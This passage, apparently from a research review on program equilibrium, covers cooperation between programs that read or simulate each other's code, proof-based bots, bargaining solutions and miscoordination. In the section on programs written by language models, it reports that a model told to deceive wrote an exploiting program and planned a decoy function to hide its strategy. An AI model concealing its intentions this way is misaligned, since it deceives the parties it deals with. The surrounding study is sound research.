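To prove it, we take any pair of strategies that meets both conditions as the target and write a single text that contains Row's part, Column's part and the strategies that hold each player to the minimax payoff. The program must also be told which player it is acting for, so that the same text can make Row insist and Column yield. The program plays its own player's part of the target if the other program has the same text. Otherwise, it holds the other player to the minimax payoff.

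If both designers submit this text, they get the target. A designer who submits anything else gets at most the minimax payoff, which is no more than the target gives, so neither gains by deviating. Conversely, no equilibrium can leave a designer with less than the minimax payoff, because each can secure that much alone. In chicken, for example, a program that always yields gets 3 or 1, whatever program it faces. In some other games, the designer needs a program that randomises to secure the minimax payoff.

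For chicken, the construction gives the following results. The fallback is always to insist, which limits a deviator to 1.

| Target | Row's part | Column's part | Can programs sustain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 | Yield | Yield | Yes: a deviator falls from 3 to at most 1 |
| 4, 1 | Insist | Yield | Yes: Row would fall from 4 to at most 1, and Column can't get more than 1 |
| 1, 4 | Yield | Insist | Yes: the same with the players exchanged |
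| 0, 0 | Insist | Insist | No: either player could get 1 by yielding |

The programs for the three sustainable outcomes have the same test and the same fallback. They differ only in their target.

There are also infinitely many targets in between. Suppose Row always yields and Column insists with probability r. The expected payoffs are 3 − 2r for Row and 3 + r for Column, which lie on the line from (3, 3) to (1, 4). Each outcome on this line is efficient and gives both players at least 1, so both designers could submit the same text aiming at it in equilibrium. Swapping the players' roles gives the line from (3, 3) to (4, 1).

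In the Nash demand game, the theorem allows outcomes that nobody would want. A player can hold the other to 0 by demanding all 100 dollars, so the minimax payoff is 0, and every pair of demands gives both players at least that. The base game has 102 equilibria in which neither player randomizes, but programs can sustain all 10,201 pairs of demands. In one of the added equilibria, both designers submit a program that demands 30 dollars from a copy of itself and 100 from any other program. They get 30 dollars each and waste the other 40, and neither can do better by changing only their own program.

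### What shared randomness adds

Tennenholtz's programs can randomise, but only independently of each other. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2007) uses an example of two firms that may enter a market to show how this limits payoffs. If both enter, each gets 1. If only one enters, it gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both stay out, neither gets anything. When the firms randomise independently, the highest average payoff they can both get is about 2.78, because sometimes both enter and sometimes neither does. A shared coin flip that picks exactly one firm to enter gives each an average of 5.

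In chicken, a shared coin helps only when flipping it gives each player more on average than mutual yielding. In the version where mutual yielding gives each player 2 and the coin flip gives each an average of 3, players who randomise independently can't both average more than 2.25.

Kalai and colleagues also show how players can randomize without an outside source of randomness. In their model, each player submits a commitment device with a target (which may be a lottery over several outcomes), a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback. If the two targets match, a fixed rule adds the numbers and drops any whole part, so that 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3, and the result picks an outcome from the lottery. As long as one player chose their number at random, the result is random too, and the other player can't bias it. If the targets don't match, each device plays its fallback. With these devices, players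 can sustain any payoffs that a shared lottery can produce, as long as each player gets at least their minimax payoff.

Programs that simulate each other can sustain almost as many outcomes if they share a random signal. Cooper and colleagues design programs that use the signal to imitate a repeated game, in which one defection can bring punishment in every later round and no program can tell which round is the last. These programs can sustain any payoffs that a shared lottery can produce, provided that each player gets strictly more than the minimax payoff. In chicken, this includes mutual yielding and the coin flip. It excludes (4, 1) and (1, 4), because the player who yields gets exactly the minimax payoff of 1. But those outcomes are equilibria of the base game, so a program that always insists and one that always yields can sustain them without testing each other.

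Mutual yielding doesn't need the shared signal either. Suppose a designer deviates by submitting a program that insists with probability q against a program that simulates it and copies the result. If ε is close to zero, the simulating program also insists with probability of about q, so the designer expects about 3 − q − 2q², which for any positive q is less than the 3 from mutual yielding. Simulating programs can therefore sustain all three outcomes in the table that Tennenholtz's programs can sustain.

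In other games, the lack of a shared signal is a handicap. Cooper and colleagues describe a trust game in which one player has 3 dollars and can keep them or send them to a partner. The money doubles when sent, and the partner either returns 4 of the 6 dollars or keeps everything. Suppose the sender's program simulates the partner's once and sends the money if the simulated partner shares. A partner who always shares gets 2 dollars. A partner whose program keeps everything a quarter of the time passes the test three times out of four. Since the simulation and the real decision are independent, this partner expects 0.75 × (0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 6) = 2.25 dollars, which is more than always sharing yields.

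In this game the sender can fix the problem by simulating the partner twice and requiring a fair result both times, which cuts the greedy partner's average to about 1.69. This works because an honest partner can submit a program that always shares and never simulates anything, which avoids endless recursion. Not every game has such a fix. In a game where three pirates divide their plunder, Cooper and colleagues prove that no programs restricted to simulation can sustain full cooperation without a shared signal. It is still unknown exactly which outcomes such programs can reach.

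### Why stability doesn't settle the choice

Programs that can read each other's source code can sustain efficient outcomes, but that doesn't mean the players will reach one. If Column's program aims at (3, 3), Row's designer can't do better than to submit the matching program. The same is true if Column's program aims at (1, 4) or (4, 1). The folk theorem establishes all three of these statements, but Row's designer can't use it to work out which program Column's designer has submitted.

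Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their construction needs "substantial coordination" for players to achieve anything but minimax play. In a footnote, they suggest a default target, such as the outcome with the largest total payoff. That would help in some games, but not in battle of the sexes, where meeting at either concert gives a total payoff of 3.

Better compliance tests don't remove the difficulty either. Tests that use proof search or simulation can accept programs despite differences in their code, but may still reject a program that aims at a different outcome. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld says that in games with different kinds of cooperation, one would want the outcome to stay good even if a program cooperates in slightly the wrong way. Researchers haven't settled which deviations a program should tolerate or how severely it should punish the rest.

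Designers might also reach an efficient outcome by trial and error, and experiments by Duclaux and colleagues provide some support for this. They computed the equilibria among eight programs for the prisoner's dilemma, including DUPOC, CUPOD and the two that always play the same action. These equilibria fall into three groups. In one the programs always cooperate and get 2 each, in another they always defect and get 0 each, and in the last they both cooperate in 11 out of 18 matches and get 1.5 on average. The researchers then simulated populations in which programs that earned more became more common. With full transparency, every population ended up in full cooperation. This result assumes one answer to the open question about proof lengths, which affects two of the pairings. Under the opposite answer, 95.9% of populations still ended up in full cooperation.

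They then limited what the programs could learn. Each program received only the probabilities that its opponent was one program or another, and it cooperated if the opponent was likely enough to be one it would have cooperated with had it known which program it was facing. Full cooperation required a sharp threshold of information. When programs required a probability of at least 0.8 and the information came from similarities in behaviour, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency level of 0.47, on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required a probability of only 0.5 needed a transparency level of 0.14, and those that required certainty needed full transparency.

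These results are encouraging, but the experiments tested only the prisoner's dilemma. The populations had to move from a bad equilibrium to one that is better for everyone, and never had to choose between efficient equilibria that favour different players.

Two theorems in the same paper suggest a less encouraging result for chicken. Any equilibrium of the base game in which the players take definite actions remains a program equilibrium at every level of transparency, including full transparency. If the programs can learn nothing about each other and the designers don't choose their programs at random, no other outcomes are possible in equilibrium. Without transparency, programs for chicken that play definite actions can therefore sustain only (4, 1) and (1, 4). Full transparency adds (3, 3) and removes neither of the others, so the designers have three outcomes to choose from instead of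 two.

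## What happens when two programs aim at different outcomes

Two programs are compatible if, when they play each other, they reach an efficient outcome that both designers prefer to a failure to cooperate. Copies of a well-built program are compatible almost by design. When the designers have never communicated, compatibility depends heavily on whether their programs happen to aim at the same outcome.

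### Different tests, same target

Oesterheld worked out how four programs for the prisoner's dilemma behave towards each other. All four aim at mutual cooperation, but they test compliance in quite different ways:

- DUPOC cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program cooperates.
- CIMCIC, a design by Critch and colleagues, cooperates if it finds a proof that its own cooperation implies the other program's cooperation.
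- PrudentBot, a design by Barasz and colleagues, needs a proof that the other program cooperates with it, plus a proof that the other program would defect against "always defect". The extra check lets it exploit programs that cooperate with everyone.
- The simulating program cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its move.

Every pair of these programs cooperates, and every pair is a program equilibrium, as long as ε isn't too large. DUPOC and the simulating program make a good example, because one uses logic and the other just runs code:

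1. If there is a proof that the simulating program cooperates, DUPOC finds it and cooperates.
2. If DUPOC cooperates, the simulating program cooperates too, whether or not it runs a simulation.
3. So if there is a proof that the simulating program cooperates, then it does cooperate. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof, and both programs cooperate.

The argument works because DUPOC and the simulating program both answer cooperation with cooperation. If the simulating program answered with some other action, step 3 would not follow.

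The copy-comparing program is incompatible with all four, since none of them has its text. PrudentBot can also fail if its test is too strict. A simulating program with ε = 5% defects against "always defect" only 95% of the time. If PrudentBot requires a proof that this rate is at least 96%, it finds none and defects, and the simulating program then defects against PrudentBot 95% of the time. A shared target therefore helps only if each program's test accepts the other's way of complying. No proof-based program passes every other program's test, either. Barasz and colleagues show that whenever two such programs behave differently towards some third one, there is a program of the same kind that cooperates with the first and defects against the second.

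### Battle of the sexes with proof-based programs

In battle of the sexes, meeting at Bach gives Row 2 and Column 1, meeting at Stravinsky gives Row 1 and Column 2, and going to different concerts gives both 0. Suppose each designer adapts DUPOC to their own favourite:

- Row's program chooses Bach if it finds a proof that Column's program chooses Bach. Otherwise it plays its fallback.
- Column's program chooses Stravinsky if it finds a proof that Row's program chooses Stravinsky. Otherwise it plays its fallback.

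The fallback can be to insist, which means going to one's own favourite anyway, or to yield, which means going to the other's. (A program that falls back on insisting goes to its favourite whatever its search turns up, so its test makes no difference.)

Barasz and colleagues work out mechanically what two proof-based programs do. They translate each program into a formula of provability logic, which studies what a proof system can prove about its own proofs. They then evaluate the formulas at levels numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each level, "there is a proof of S" counts as true if S holds at every lower level. Level 0 has no lower levels, so every such claim counts as true there. As the level increases, each program changes its action only finitely many times, and the action it settles on is the one it plays. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* (Mennen, 2017) extends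 the definitions to other games.

If two programs both aim at Bach, both tests succeed at level 0, so both choose Bach. At level 1, each test requires the other program to have chosen Bach at level 0, which it did, so both choose Bach again. The same happens at every later level, so the players both choose Bach whatever the fallbacks are.

When the two programs have different targets, both tests succeed again at level 0, so Row's program chooses Bach and Column's chooses Stravinsky. At level 1, Row's test fails because it requires Column's program to have chosen Bach at level 0. Column's test fails in the same way. Both tests also fail at every higher level, because level 0 lies below them all. Neither proof exists, so the fallbacks determine the outcome.

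We can check without the ladder that both searches fail. If Column's fallback is to insist, Column's program never chooses Bach, and a sound proof system can't prove that it does. If Column's fallback is to yield, its program chooses Bach only when its own search fails, so Row's program would need a proof that Column's search fails. An inconsistent system proves everything, so no search in it would fail. A proof that some search fails would therefore also prove that the system is consistent, which a consistent system of this kind can't do, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The same reasoning applies to Column's search.

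| | Column's program falls back on insisting | Column's program falls back on yielding |
|---|---|---|
| **Row's program falls back on insisting** | 0, 0 (each at their own favourite) | 2, 1 (both at Bach) |
| **Row's program falls back on yielding** | 1, 2 (both at Stravinsky) | 0, 0 (each at the other's favourite) |

Two stubborn programs miss each other, and so do two polite ones. The players meet only if one program insists and the other yields.

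The ladder describes searches of unlimited length, but the table also holds for programs that give up after a fixed number of characters. The only difficult case is two polite programs. If we read "cooperate" as Bach and "defect" as Stravinsky, Row's polite program is DUPOC and Column's is its mirror image, CUPOD. Duclaux and colleagues proved that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates when the two meet, so Row goes to Stravinsky and Column goes to Bach. Their theorem is about the prisoner's dilemma, but it also applies here because these programs never refer to payoffs.

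The table is battle of the sexes again, with fallbacks in place of concerts. In their list of open problems, Barasz and colleagues write that the natural counterparts of their programs turn any finite game into a "coordination or bargaining game", and say they offer no insight into how to resolve it.

Two polite programs can still meet if one of them has a stronger proof system. Suppose Row's program may also assume that the ordinary system is consistent, as PrudentBot does in its second check. On the ladder, this means that Row's test ignores level 0:

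| Level | Row's program | Column's program |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Bach | Stravinsky |
| 1 | Bach (its test ignores level 0) | Bach (its test fails, so it yields) |
| 2 and above | Bach (its test succeeds) | Bach (its test fails, so it yields) |

Row's program can now prove that Column's search fails and that Column's program will yield, so the players meet at Bach, Row's favourite. If both programs have the stronger system, both tests pass at level 1 and fail from level 2 on, so the players again fail to meet.

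### Chicken with proof-based programs

In chicken, Row's designer might aim for Row to insist alone, and Column's designer for the reverse. Each program then insists if it finds a proof that the other yields, and otherwise plays its fallback. At level 0 both insist. Each test requires the other program to have yielded there, so both tests fail at every later level. With payoffs of 3 each for mutual yielding, 4 and 1 when one player insists alone, and 0 for a crash, the results are:

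| | Column's program falls back on insisting | Column's program falls back on yielding |
|---|---|---|
| **Row's program falls back on insisting** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Row's program falls back on yielding** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

This time two polite programs both yield, which is an efficient outcome, though not the one either designer aimed for. In the version of chicken where mutual yielding gives each player 2 and insisting alone gives 5, a shared coin flip between (5, 1) and (1, 5) would give them more, 3 each on average.

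When searches are limited, there is also a short proof that both programs yield in the polite case. The two programs have the same code, so they play the same action. If either found a proof that the other yields, both would insist, and the proof's conclusion would be false. Neither search can therefore succeed, and each program yields when its search fails. Duclaux and colleagues use AntiBot, a program with the same structure, to show that proving a search has failed can require a proof longer than the search's limit.

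A stronger proof system also changes the result here. If only Row's program has one, it proves that Column's program will yield, so it insists. The outcome moves from (3, 3) to (4, 1), which helps Row and hurts Column. In battle of the sexes, the same advantage helped both players.

The fallback can matter more than the target. Suppose Row's designer aims at mutual yielding, with insisting as the fallback, while Column's designer greedily aims for (1, 4), with yielding as the fallback. Row's program looks for a proof that Column's program yields. Column's program yields only because its own search fails, so no such proof exists, and Row's program insists. Column's program looks for a proof that Row's program yields, but that is false, so the search fails and Column's program yields. Row gets 4, the best possible payoff, even though its designer had the more modest target, and Column gets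 only its minimax payoff of 1.

### Programs that simulate each other

A simulating program for battle of the sexes needs a starting move, and each designer will naturally choose their own favourite. For example, Row's program might choose Bach with probability 5%, and otherwise simulate Column's program and go to the same concert. Column's program would do the same, with Stravinsky in place of Bach.

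Each real program starts a chain of simulations, in which Row's and Column's programs alternate until one of them stops and chooses its favourite. Every program further up the chain copies that choice. The result therefore depends only on the depth at which the chain stops, where depth 0 means that the real program runs no simulation:

| Depth at which the chain stops | Row's program chooses | Column's program chooses |
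|---|---|---|
| 0 | Bach | Stravinsky |
| 1 | Stravinsky | Bach |
| 2 | Bach | Stravinsky |
| 3 | Stravinsky | Bach |

At even depths each program chooses its own favourite, and at odd depths it chooses the other's. The probability of an even depth is

0.05 + 0.95² × 0.05 + 0.95⁴ × 0.05 + … = 0.05 / (1 − 0.95²) ≈ 0.513.

If the programs draw their random numbers independently, the players meet when one chain stops at an even depth and the other at an odd depth. They meet at Bach with probability 0.513 × 0.487 ≈ 0.25 and at Stravinsky with the same probability, so they fail to meet about half the time. Each player's expected payoff is 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 ≈ 0.75, slightly more than the 2/3 they would get in the random equilibrium of the base game, but less than the 1 each could get by always giving way to a player who insists.

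Cooper and colleagues let programs use a shared random signal to decide when to stop, so that both chains have the same depth. This makes more outcomes possible in the prisoner's dilemma. Here, however, both players always get 0, because the programs choose different concerts in every row of the table. The same thing happens in a repeated game if two people each start at their own favourite concert and then always go where the other went last time. The shared signal would help if the designers used it to choose the concert, but both would have to know which signal means Bach.

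In chicken, the corresponding program insists 5% of the time without simulating. Otherwise it simulates the other program, then yields if the other insists and insists if the other yields. The program again insists at even depths and yields at odd ones. With independent random numbers, each player's expected payoff is about 1.96. If the simulation chains have equal depth, the players crash 51% of the time and both yield otherwise, so each player's expected payoff is about 1.46.

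The two kinds of program coordinate surprisingly well with each other. Suppose that in battle of the sexes Row uses the proof-based program and Column uses the simulating one. Column's program chooses Stravinsky outright 5% of the time, so there is no proof that it chooses Bach, and Row's program plays its fallback. If the fallback is to yield and choose Stravinsky, Column's program chooses Stravinsky whether or not it simulates, so the players always coordinate. If the fallback is to insist on Bach, Column's program also chooses Bach 95% of the time, which gives Row 1.9 and Column 0.95 on average. Oesterheld explains that the simulating program is compatible with others in the prisoner's dilemma because playing against it is like playing against a copy. In battle of the sexes, this means that it nearly always makes the same choice as its opponent, so a designer who expects to face it does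 best to insist.

### Miscoordination, mutual punishment and one-sided yielding

The clashes so far involve miscoordination, in which each player plays its part of a different equilibrium, and neither program is designed to harm the other player. Row goes to Bach and Column to Stravinsky if each plays its part of its own favourite equilibrium. They do the reverse if both are polite and play their parts of each other's favourite.

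In mutual punishment, each program treats the other as a defector and plays an action meant to hurt it. A crash in chicken could be mutual punishment, or it could be two programs each playing their part of their own favourite equilibrium. Refusing to swerve is both a player's part of its favourite equilibrium and the harshest punishment available, so we can't tell from the payoffs which one the designer intended.

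The Nash demand game separates them. Suppose each designer aims to get 70 of the 100 dollars and leave 30 for the other. The two programs have different targets, so both tests fail. A program can then insist on 70, yield by demanding 30, or punish by demanding all 100:

| | Column's program insists (70) | Column's program yields (30) | Column's program punishes (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row's program insists (70)** | 0, 0 | 70, 30 | 0, 0 |
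| **Row's program yields (30)** | 30, 70 | 30, 30 | 0, 0 |
| **Row's program punishes (100)** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Two insisting programs leave the players with nothing, and so do two punishing programs. But if the other program yields, an insisting program accepts the concession and gets 70, while a punishing program rejects it and the whole sum is lost. A designer can therefore end a dispute with an insisting program by submitting a program that yields, but cannot end a dispute with a punishing program this way.

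If only one program yields, the players divide all 100 dollars, though that program's designer gets less than half of what they aimed for. If both yield, the players get 30 dollars each and leave 40 unclaimed, which is still much better than the 0 they get in battle of the sexes when both programs yield. How much the players lose when both programs yield depends on whether the two concessions are compatible.

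Two programs that punish each other can do better than two that each insist on their preferred outcome. In battle of the sexes, Column's program can hold Row to 2/3 by going to Bach one time in three, and Row's program can hold Column to 2/3 by going to Bach two times in three. If both programs do this, they play the random equilibrium, and each player gets 2/3 on average. If both insisted, each player would get 0. Punishment does better here because the harshest punishment is a random choice, so the players sometimes choose the same concert.

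Either failure can happen even when both programs work as their designers intended. DiGiovanni and colleagues describe a scheduling game in which two people have AI assistants negotiate a meeting time. Each person submits the program that is best given their beliefs about the other's program. One assistant then settles on the first slot and the other on the second, which is the worst possible result.

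### What a harsh fallback costs

If two programs have the same target and recognise each other, their fallbacks never run, and a designer can make the fallback as harsh as possible at no cost. Tennenholtz's folk theorem uses the harshest fallback for this reason. Things change when the targets might differ. Let q be the chance that they match, v a designer's payoff from the shared target, and f the designer's payoff when both programs play their fallbacks. The designer then expects

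q × v + (1 − q) × f.

A harsher fallback changes only f, the payoff when the programs don't match. In a program equilibrium built from matching programs, the probability of a match, q, is 1, so f doesn't affect the expected payoff. It does matter to a designer who has to guess the other program, because q is then less than 1.

A fallback only needs to be harsh enough to make deviation unprofitable. In chicken with a target of (3, 3), suppose the fallback is to insist with probability r. A deviator who yields gets 3 − 2r on average, and one who insists gets 4 − 4r. If both programs play this fallback, each designer gets (1 − r)(3 + 2r) on average.

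| Chance of insisting in the fallback | Most a deviator can get | Each player's payoff when both programs fall back |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 3 | 2.625 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

All three fallbacks sustain mutual yielding in equilibrium, because no deviator gets more than 3. Designers who both use the mildest fallback expect 2.96 each if their targets match 90% of the time, and 2.81 if they match half the time. Designers who both use the harshest expect 2.70 and 1.50.

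Two designers who use the harshest fallback lose 3 each in every mismatch, compared with 0.375 each for the mildest, so the harshest is better only if it makes mismatches more than eight times rarer. It could make them rarer by pushing designers towards the same target. But designers submit their programs without seeing each other's, so the threat of a harsh fallback can influence a designer only if they expect it in advance.

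The more unequal a target is, the more firmly a program must insist on it to keep it stable. A designer who wants (4, 1) must make sure that Column can't get more than 1 by deviating, and only a program that always insists does this. If two designers have opposite targets this unequal and both want them to be stable, their programs will therefore crash.

Mennen's article constructs programs that improve on an equilibrium of the base game. Each program plays a better target outcome if it can prove that the others will too, and otherwise falls back to the original equilibrium. In chicken, if the original equilibrium is the random one, this construction corresponds to the middle row of the table. But chicken has two other equilibria, and if designers choose different equilibria to fall back to, their programs can miscoordinate in the fallback too.

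A designer acting alone can sometimes do better with the harsh fallback. Suppose the targets don't match and the other program insists only a quarter of the time. A program that always insists then gets 3, compared with 2.625 under the mild fallback, and the other player gets 0.75. If the other program always insists, the harsh fallback gives 0 and the mild one 0.75. Choosing a fallback is therefore another game of chicken, in which each designer would like to be the only harsh one and both do badly if both are harsh.

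### Programs written by language models

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner provide some evidence of the programs designers write in practice. They had the language model Kimi K2 submit programs for two games over ten rounds. One was a ten-move prisoner's dilemma. The other was the Coin Game, in which two players move around a small grid and collect red and blue coins. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. The researchers told the model in some cases just to maximise its score, in others to do so cooperatively and without deception, and in others to deceive where it helped.

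Difficulty reading programs wasn't the main obstacle. A separate test used 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and had models predict whether each would cooperate throughout against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with the programs' names hidden, and 84% of the time with nearly all names replaced by random strings.

The models usually responded to their opponents' code. A second language model, acting as judge, found that only 9.9% of the programs from the second round on had no link to the opponent's previous program. Models with cooperative instructions mostly wrote defences against exploitation and occasionally borrowed the opponent's logic. Models with deceptive instructions attempted exploitation most often, and only they regularly used feints. In one Coin Game match, a model with deceptive instructions identified that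 its opponent followed a fixed greedy rule, and wrote a program that predicted the opponent's next move and chose the best reply. Its plan included a decoy function to hide this, but the decoy was missing from the code it submitted.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and settled on variants of tit for tat. They also relied less on the opponent's code after the first round and more on the history of play. A tit-for-tat program has a target and a fallback like any other, and it never uses the fallback against another program that starts by cooperating.

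In a further, more direct test of compatibility, the researchers asked pairs of DeepSeek-V3 models to write programs that cooperate with similar programs, without letting the models coordinate. Over ten matches of 20 moves each, the programs cooperated 85.5% of the time. After a move in which both had cooperated, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. Separately written programs can evidently cooperate despite differences in their code. But the instructions gave both models the same target and suggested cooperating at first and using tit for tat when in doubt.

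None of these experiments shows what happens when the designers' targets differ. Both games have several efficient outcomes, as the four-round prisoner's dilemma does, but each game had an obvious target for a cooperative model. In the prisoner's dilemma, full cooperation is symmetric and has the highest total payoff. The same is true in the Coin Game when each player takes only their own colour.

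Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner mention MLGym, a benchmark in which language models write programs for battle of the sexes. These programs play against simple ones that choose at random, so no model has to guess which concert another designer is aiming for.

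## Rules for choosing one efficient outcome, and where they disagree

Designers could try to prevent clashes between their programs by using a rule to choose their targets. If both use the same rule, and it picks a single outcome from every game, their programs will have the same target even if the designers never communicate.

Economists call a rule for choosing one efficient outcome a bargaining solution. The choice depends on the payoffs that the players can reach together and on the disagreement point, which is the pair of payoffs they receive if they reach no agreement. Nash proposed a solution in 1950, and other economists have since proposed rivals. There are good arguments for several of these solutions, but they often give different outcomes.

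### Four bargaining solutions

Write u₁ and u₂ for the payoffs of Row and Column, and d₁ and d₂ for their disagreement payoffs, so that u₁ − d₁ is what Row gains from an agreement. Let b₁ be the most Row can get in any outcome that gives Column at least d₂, and define b₂ in the same way for Column. Four rules come up most often:

| Rule | The efficient outcome it chooses |
|---|---|
| Nash | The one with the largest product of gains, (u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) |
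| Kalai–Smorodinsky | The one where each player gets the same fraction of their largest possible gain: (u₁ − d₁)/(b₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂)/(b₂ − d₂) |
| Egalitarian | The one where the smaller of the two gains is as large as possible |
| Utilitarian | The one with the largest total, u₁ + u₂ |

Nash did not begin with the product. As Serrano (2004) explains in *Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003*, he listed four properties that a reasonable rule should have:

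- Efficiency: the rule chooses an efficient outcome.
- Symmetry: if swapping the players leaves the problem unchanged, both get the same payoff.
- Scale invariance: measuring a player's payoffs in different units, or from a different zero, doesn't change which outcome the rule chooses.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some outcomes that the rule did not choose become unavailable, its choice stays the same.

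Nash then proved that, when the players can use lotteries, the only rule with all four properties is the one that maximises the product of their gains.

The rule Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975 keeps the first three properties but replaces the last with a monotonicity condition. If new outcomes become available and the most Row could get stays the same, Column must not end up with less. The same holds with the players exchanged.

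The egalitarian and utilitarian rules both give up scale invariance. In return, the egalitarian rule offers a stronger guarantee: new outcomes never make either player worse off, at least in games where the players can equalise their gains without waste. The usual argument for the utilitarian rule, which goes back to the economist John Harsanyi, is that someone with an equal chance of being either player would want the players' total payoff to be as large as possible.

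No rule has every property on these lists, so a designer has to decide which properties to give up. Stastny and colleagues write in their March 2021 draft that the experimental evidence about which rule people prefer is inconclusive.

### The four rules in battle of the sexes

Take the battle of the sexes in which meeting at Bach pays (4, 1), meeting at Stravinsky pays (2, 2), and a failure to meet pays (0, 0), which serves as the disagreement point. If the players use a shared lottery that sends both to Bach with probability p and both to Stravinsky otherwise, Row expects 2 + 2p and Column expects 2 − p. Each rule then amounts to a choice of p:

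- Utilitarian: the total is 4 + p, which is largest at p = 1. The players always go to Bach and get (4, 1).
- Egalitarian: Column never gets more than Row, so the rule makes Column's payoff as large as possible. That means p = 0 and (2, 2).
- Nash: the product is (2 + 2p)(2 − p) = 4 + 2p − 2p². It is largest at p = 1/2, where it equals 4.5, compared with 4 at either concert. The players get (3, 1.5).
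- Kalai–Smorodinsky: Row can hope for 4 at most and Column for 2, so Row must get twice as much as Column. Solving 2 + 2p = 2(2 − p) gives p = 1/2 and (3, 1.5) again.

Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky agree here because both rules are efficient, symmetric and scale-invariant. Doubling Column's payoffs gives a symmetric game with payoffs (4, 2) and (2, 4). Efficiency and symmetry require both rules to choose (3, 3) in that game, so by scale invariance they must choose the corresponding outcome in the original game, which is (3, 1.5).

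Sincere disagreement about fairness leaves the players as badly off as greed does. If Row's designer is a utilitarian and Column's an egalitarian, Row's program chooses Bach, Column's chooses Stravinsky, and both players get 0. Each rule favours its designer's own player, so the designers' choice of rules could be selfish. If they exchange rules, each rule favours the other designer's player, but Row's program then chooses Stravinsky, Column's chooses Bach, and both players still get 0.

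### Units, options and the disagreement point

Multiplying all of Column's payoffs by the same positive number doesn't change what Column wants, but it can change what a rule recommends:

| Column's payoffs | Bach | Stravinsky | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | Always Bach | Always Stravinsky | Half and half |
| Doubled | 4, 2 | 2, 4 | Any lottery | Half and half | Half and half |
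| Multiplied by four | 4, 4 | 2, 8 | Always Stravinsky | Always Bach | Half and half |

In the bottom row, the utilitarian and the egalitarian each choose the concert that the other chose in the top row. A utilitarian could reply that a point should represent the same amount of well-being for both players. That may be right, but the payoff matrix doesn't show how to convert the payoffs into such units. Two utilitarian designers who convert them differently can choose conflicting outcomes, just as a utilitarian and an egalitarian can.

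The scale-invariant rules avoid this problem but have others. Suppose Column comes to like Bach better, so that meeting there pays (4, 1.4) instead of (4, 1). No outcome is worse for anyone, yet the Nash rule now selects Bach every time, and Column's payoff falls from 1.5 to 1.4. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, Column's payoff instead rises to about 1.63.

Adding an outcome that nobody would choose can change what the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule selects. If the original game gains an outcome that pays (5, 0), Row's highest possible payoff rises from 4 to 5, and the rule's selection moves from (3, 1.5) to about (3.33, 1.33), although the new outcome is not part of the agreement. The Nash rule still selects (3, 1.5).

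In an example adapted from Serrano, the two rules divide 100 dollars differently. Row values every dollar equally, while Column values the first 50 as much as Row does and any further dollar at almost nothing. The Nash rule gives each player 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives Row about 67 and Column about 33, because Row could benefit from all 100 dollars and Column from only about half of them. A designer could reasonably defend either division.

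Then there is the disagreement point. In chicken with a hurried driver, the players get (9, 1) if only Row insists, (1, 4) if only Column insists, (3, 3) if both yield and (0, 0) if they crash. A shared lottery decides who insists. The table lists the probability that each rule gives Row, followed by the expected payoffs, for three possible disagreement points:

| If they don't agree | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian | Utilitarian |
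|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both insist (0, 0) | 60%: 5.83, 2.19 | 54%: 5.34, 2.37 | 27%: 3.18, 3.18 | 100%: 9, 1 |
| Each gets the minimax payoff (1, 1) | 50%: 5, 2.5 | 50%: 5, 2.5 | 27%: 3.18, 3.18 | 100%: 9, 1 |
| Both yield (3, 3) | 29%: 3.33, 3.13 | 29%: 3.33, 3.13 | 27%: 3.18, 3.18 | 100%: 9, 1 |

The utilitarian rule doesn't depend on the disagreement point, so in the bottom row it gives Column less than Column would get without an agreement. The egalitarian rule picks the same outcome in every row only because all three disagreement points give both players the same payoff. Under the Nash rule, the choice of disagreement point can change Row's payoff by 2.5.

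All three are defensible. In a program game, the players fail to agree when the compliance tests fail, and their payoffs then depend on both fallbacks. The designers choose those fallbacks, so the rule needs an input they have yet to decide. Row's designer also has a reason to make the fallback harsh, because under the Nash rule Row does best when the alternative is a crash.

People face this problem too. Radzvilas (2016), in *Hypothetical Bargaining and the Equilibrium Selection Problem in Non-Cooperative Games*, discusses a theory that people choose their actions by asking what they would agree to if they could bargain openly. The theory uses the Nash rule, which needs a disagreement point, but in a game with several equilibria any of them could serve as one. Players who start from different disagreement points can reach different agreements, and choosing a disagreement point means choosing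 among the equilibria, which is the original problem.

### Policies trained separately

The March 2021 draft by Stastny and colleagues contains early experimental evidence of how much players lose through such disagreements. They used machine learning to train policies, which are strategies for a repeated game, to play the battle of the sexes with payoffs (4, 1) and (2, 2). The policies could observe each other's past moves but could not read each other's code. The experiments therefore provide evidence about what happens when targets differ, but they did not test whether reading source code would help.

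One of their algorithms, a variant of approximate Markov tit for tat, takes a rule as input. It trains one policy to cooperate as the rule recommends and another to punish, and it switches to punishment when it detects a defection. The researchers ran it with the utilitarian rule and with an inequity-averse rule, which subtracts a penalty for unequal earnings from the total. They then compared self-play, in which both policies come from the same training run, with cross-play, in which they come from different runs. The average payoffs over 40 runs were:

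| Rules | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Both utilitarian | 3.97, 1.01 | 3.87, 0.97 |
| Both inequity-averse | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.00, 2.00 |
| One of each | – | 0.00, 0.00 |

Separate training did almost no harm as long as the rules matched. When the rules differed, the players got nothing, regardless of which player followed which rule.

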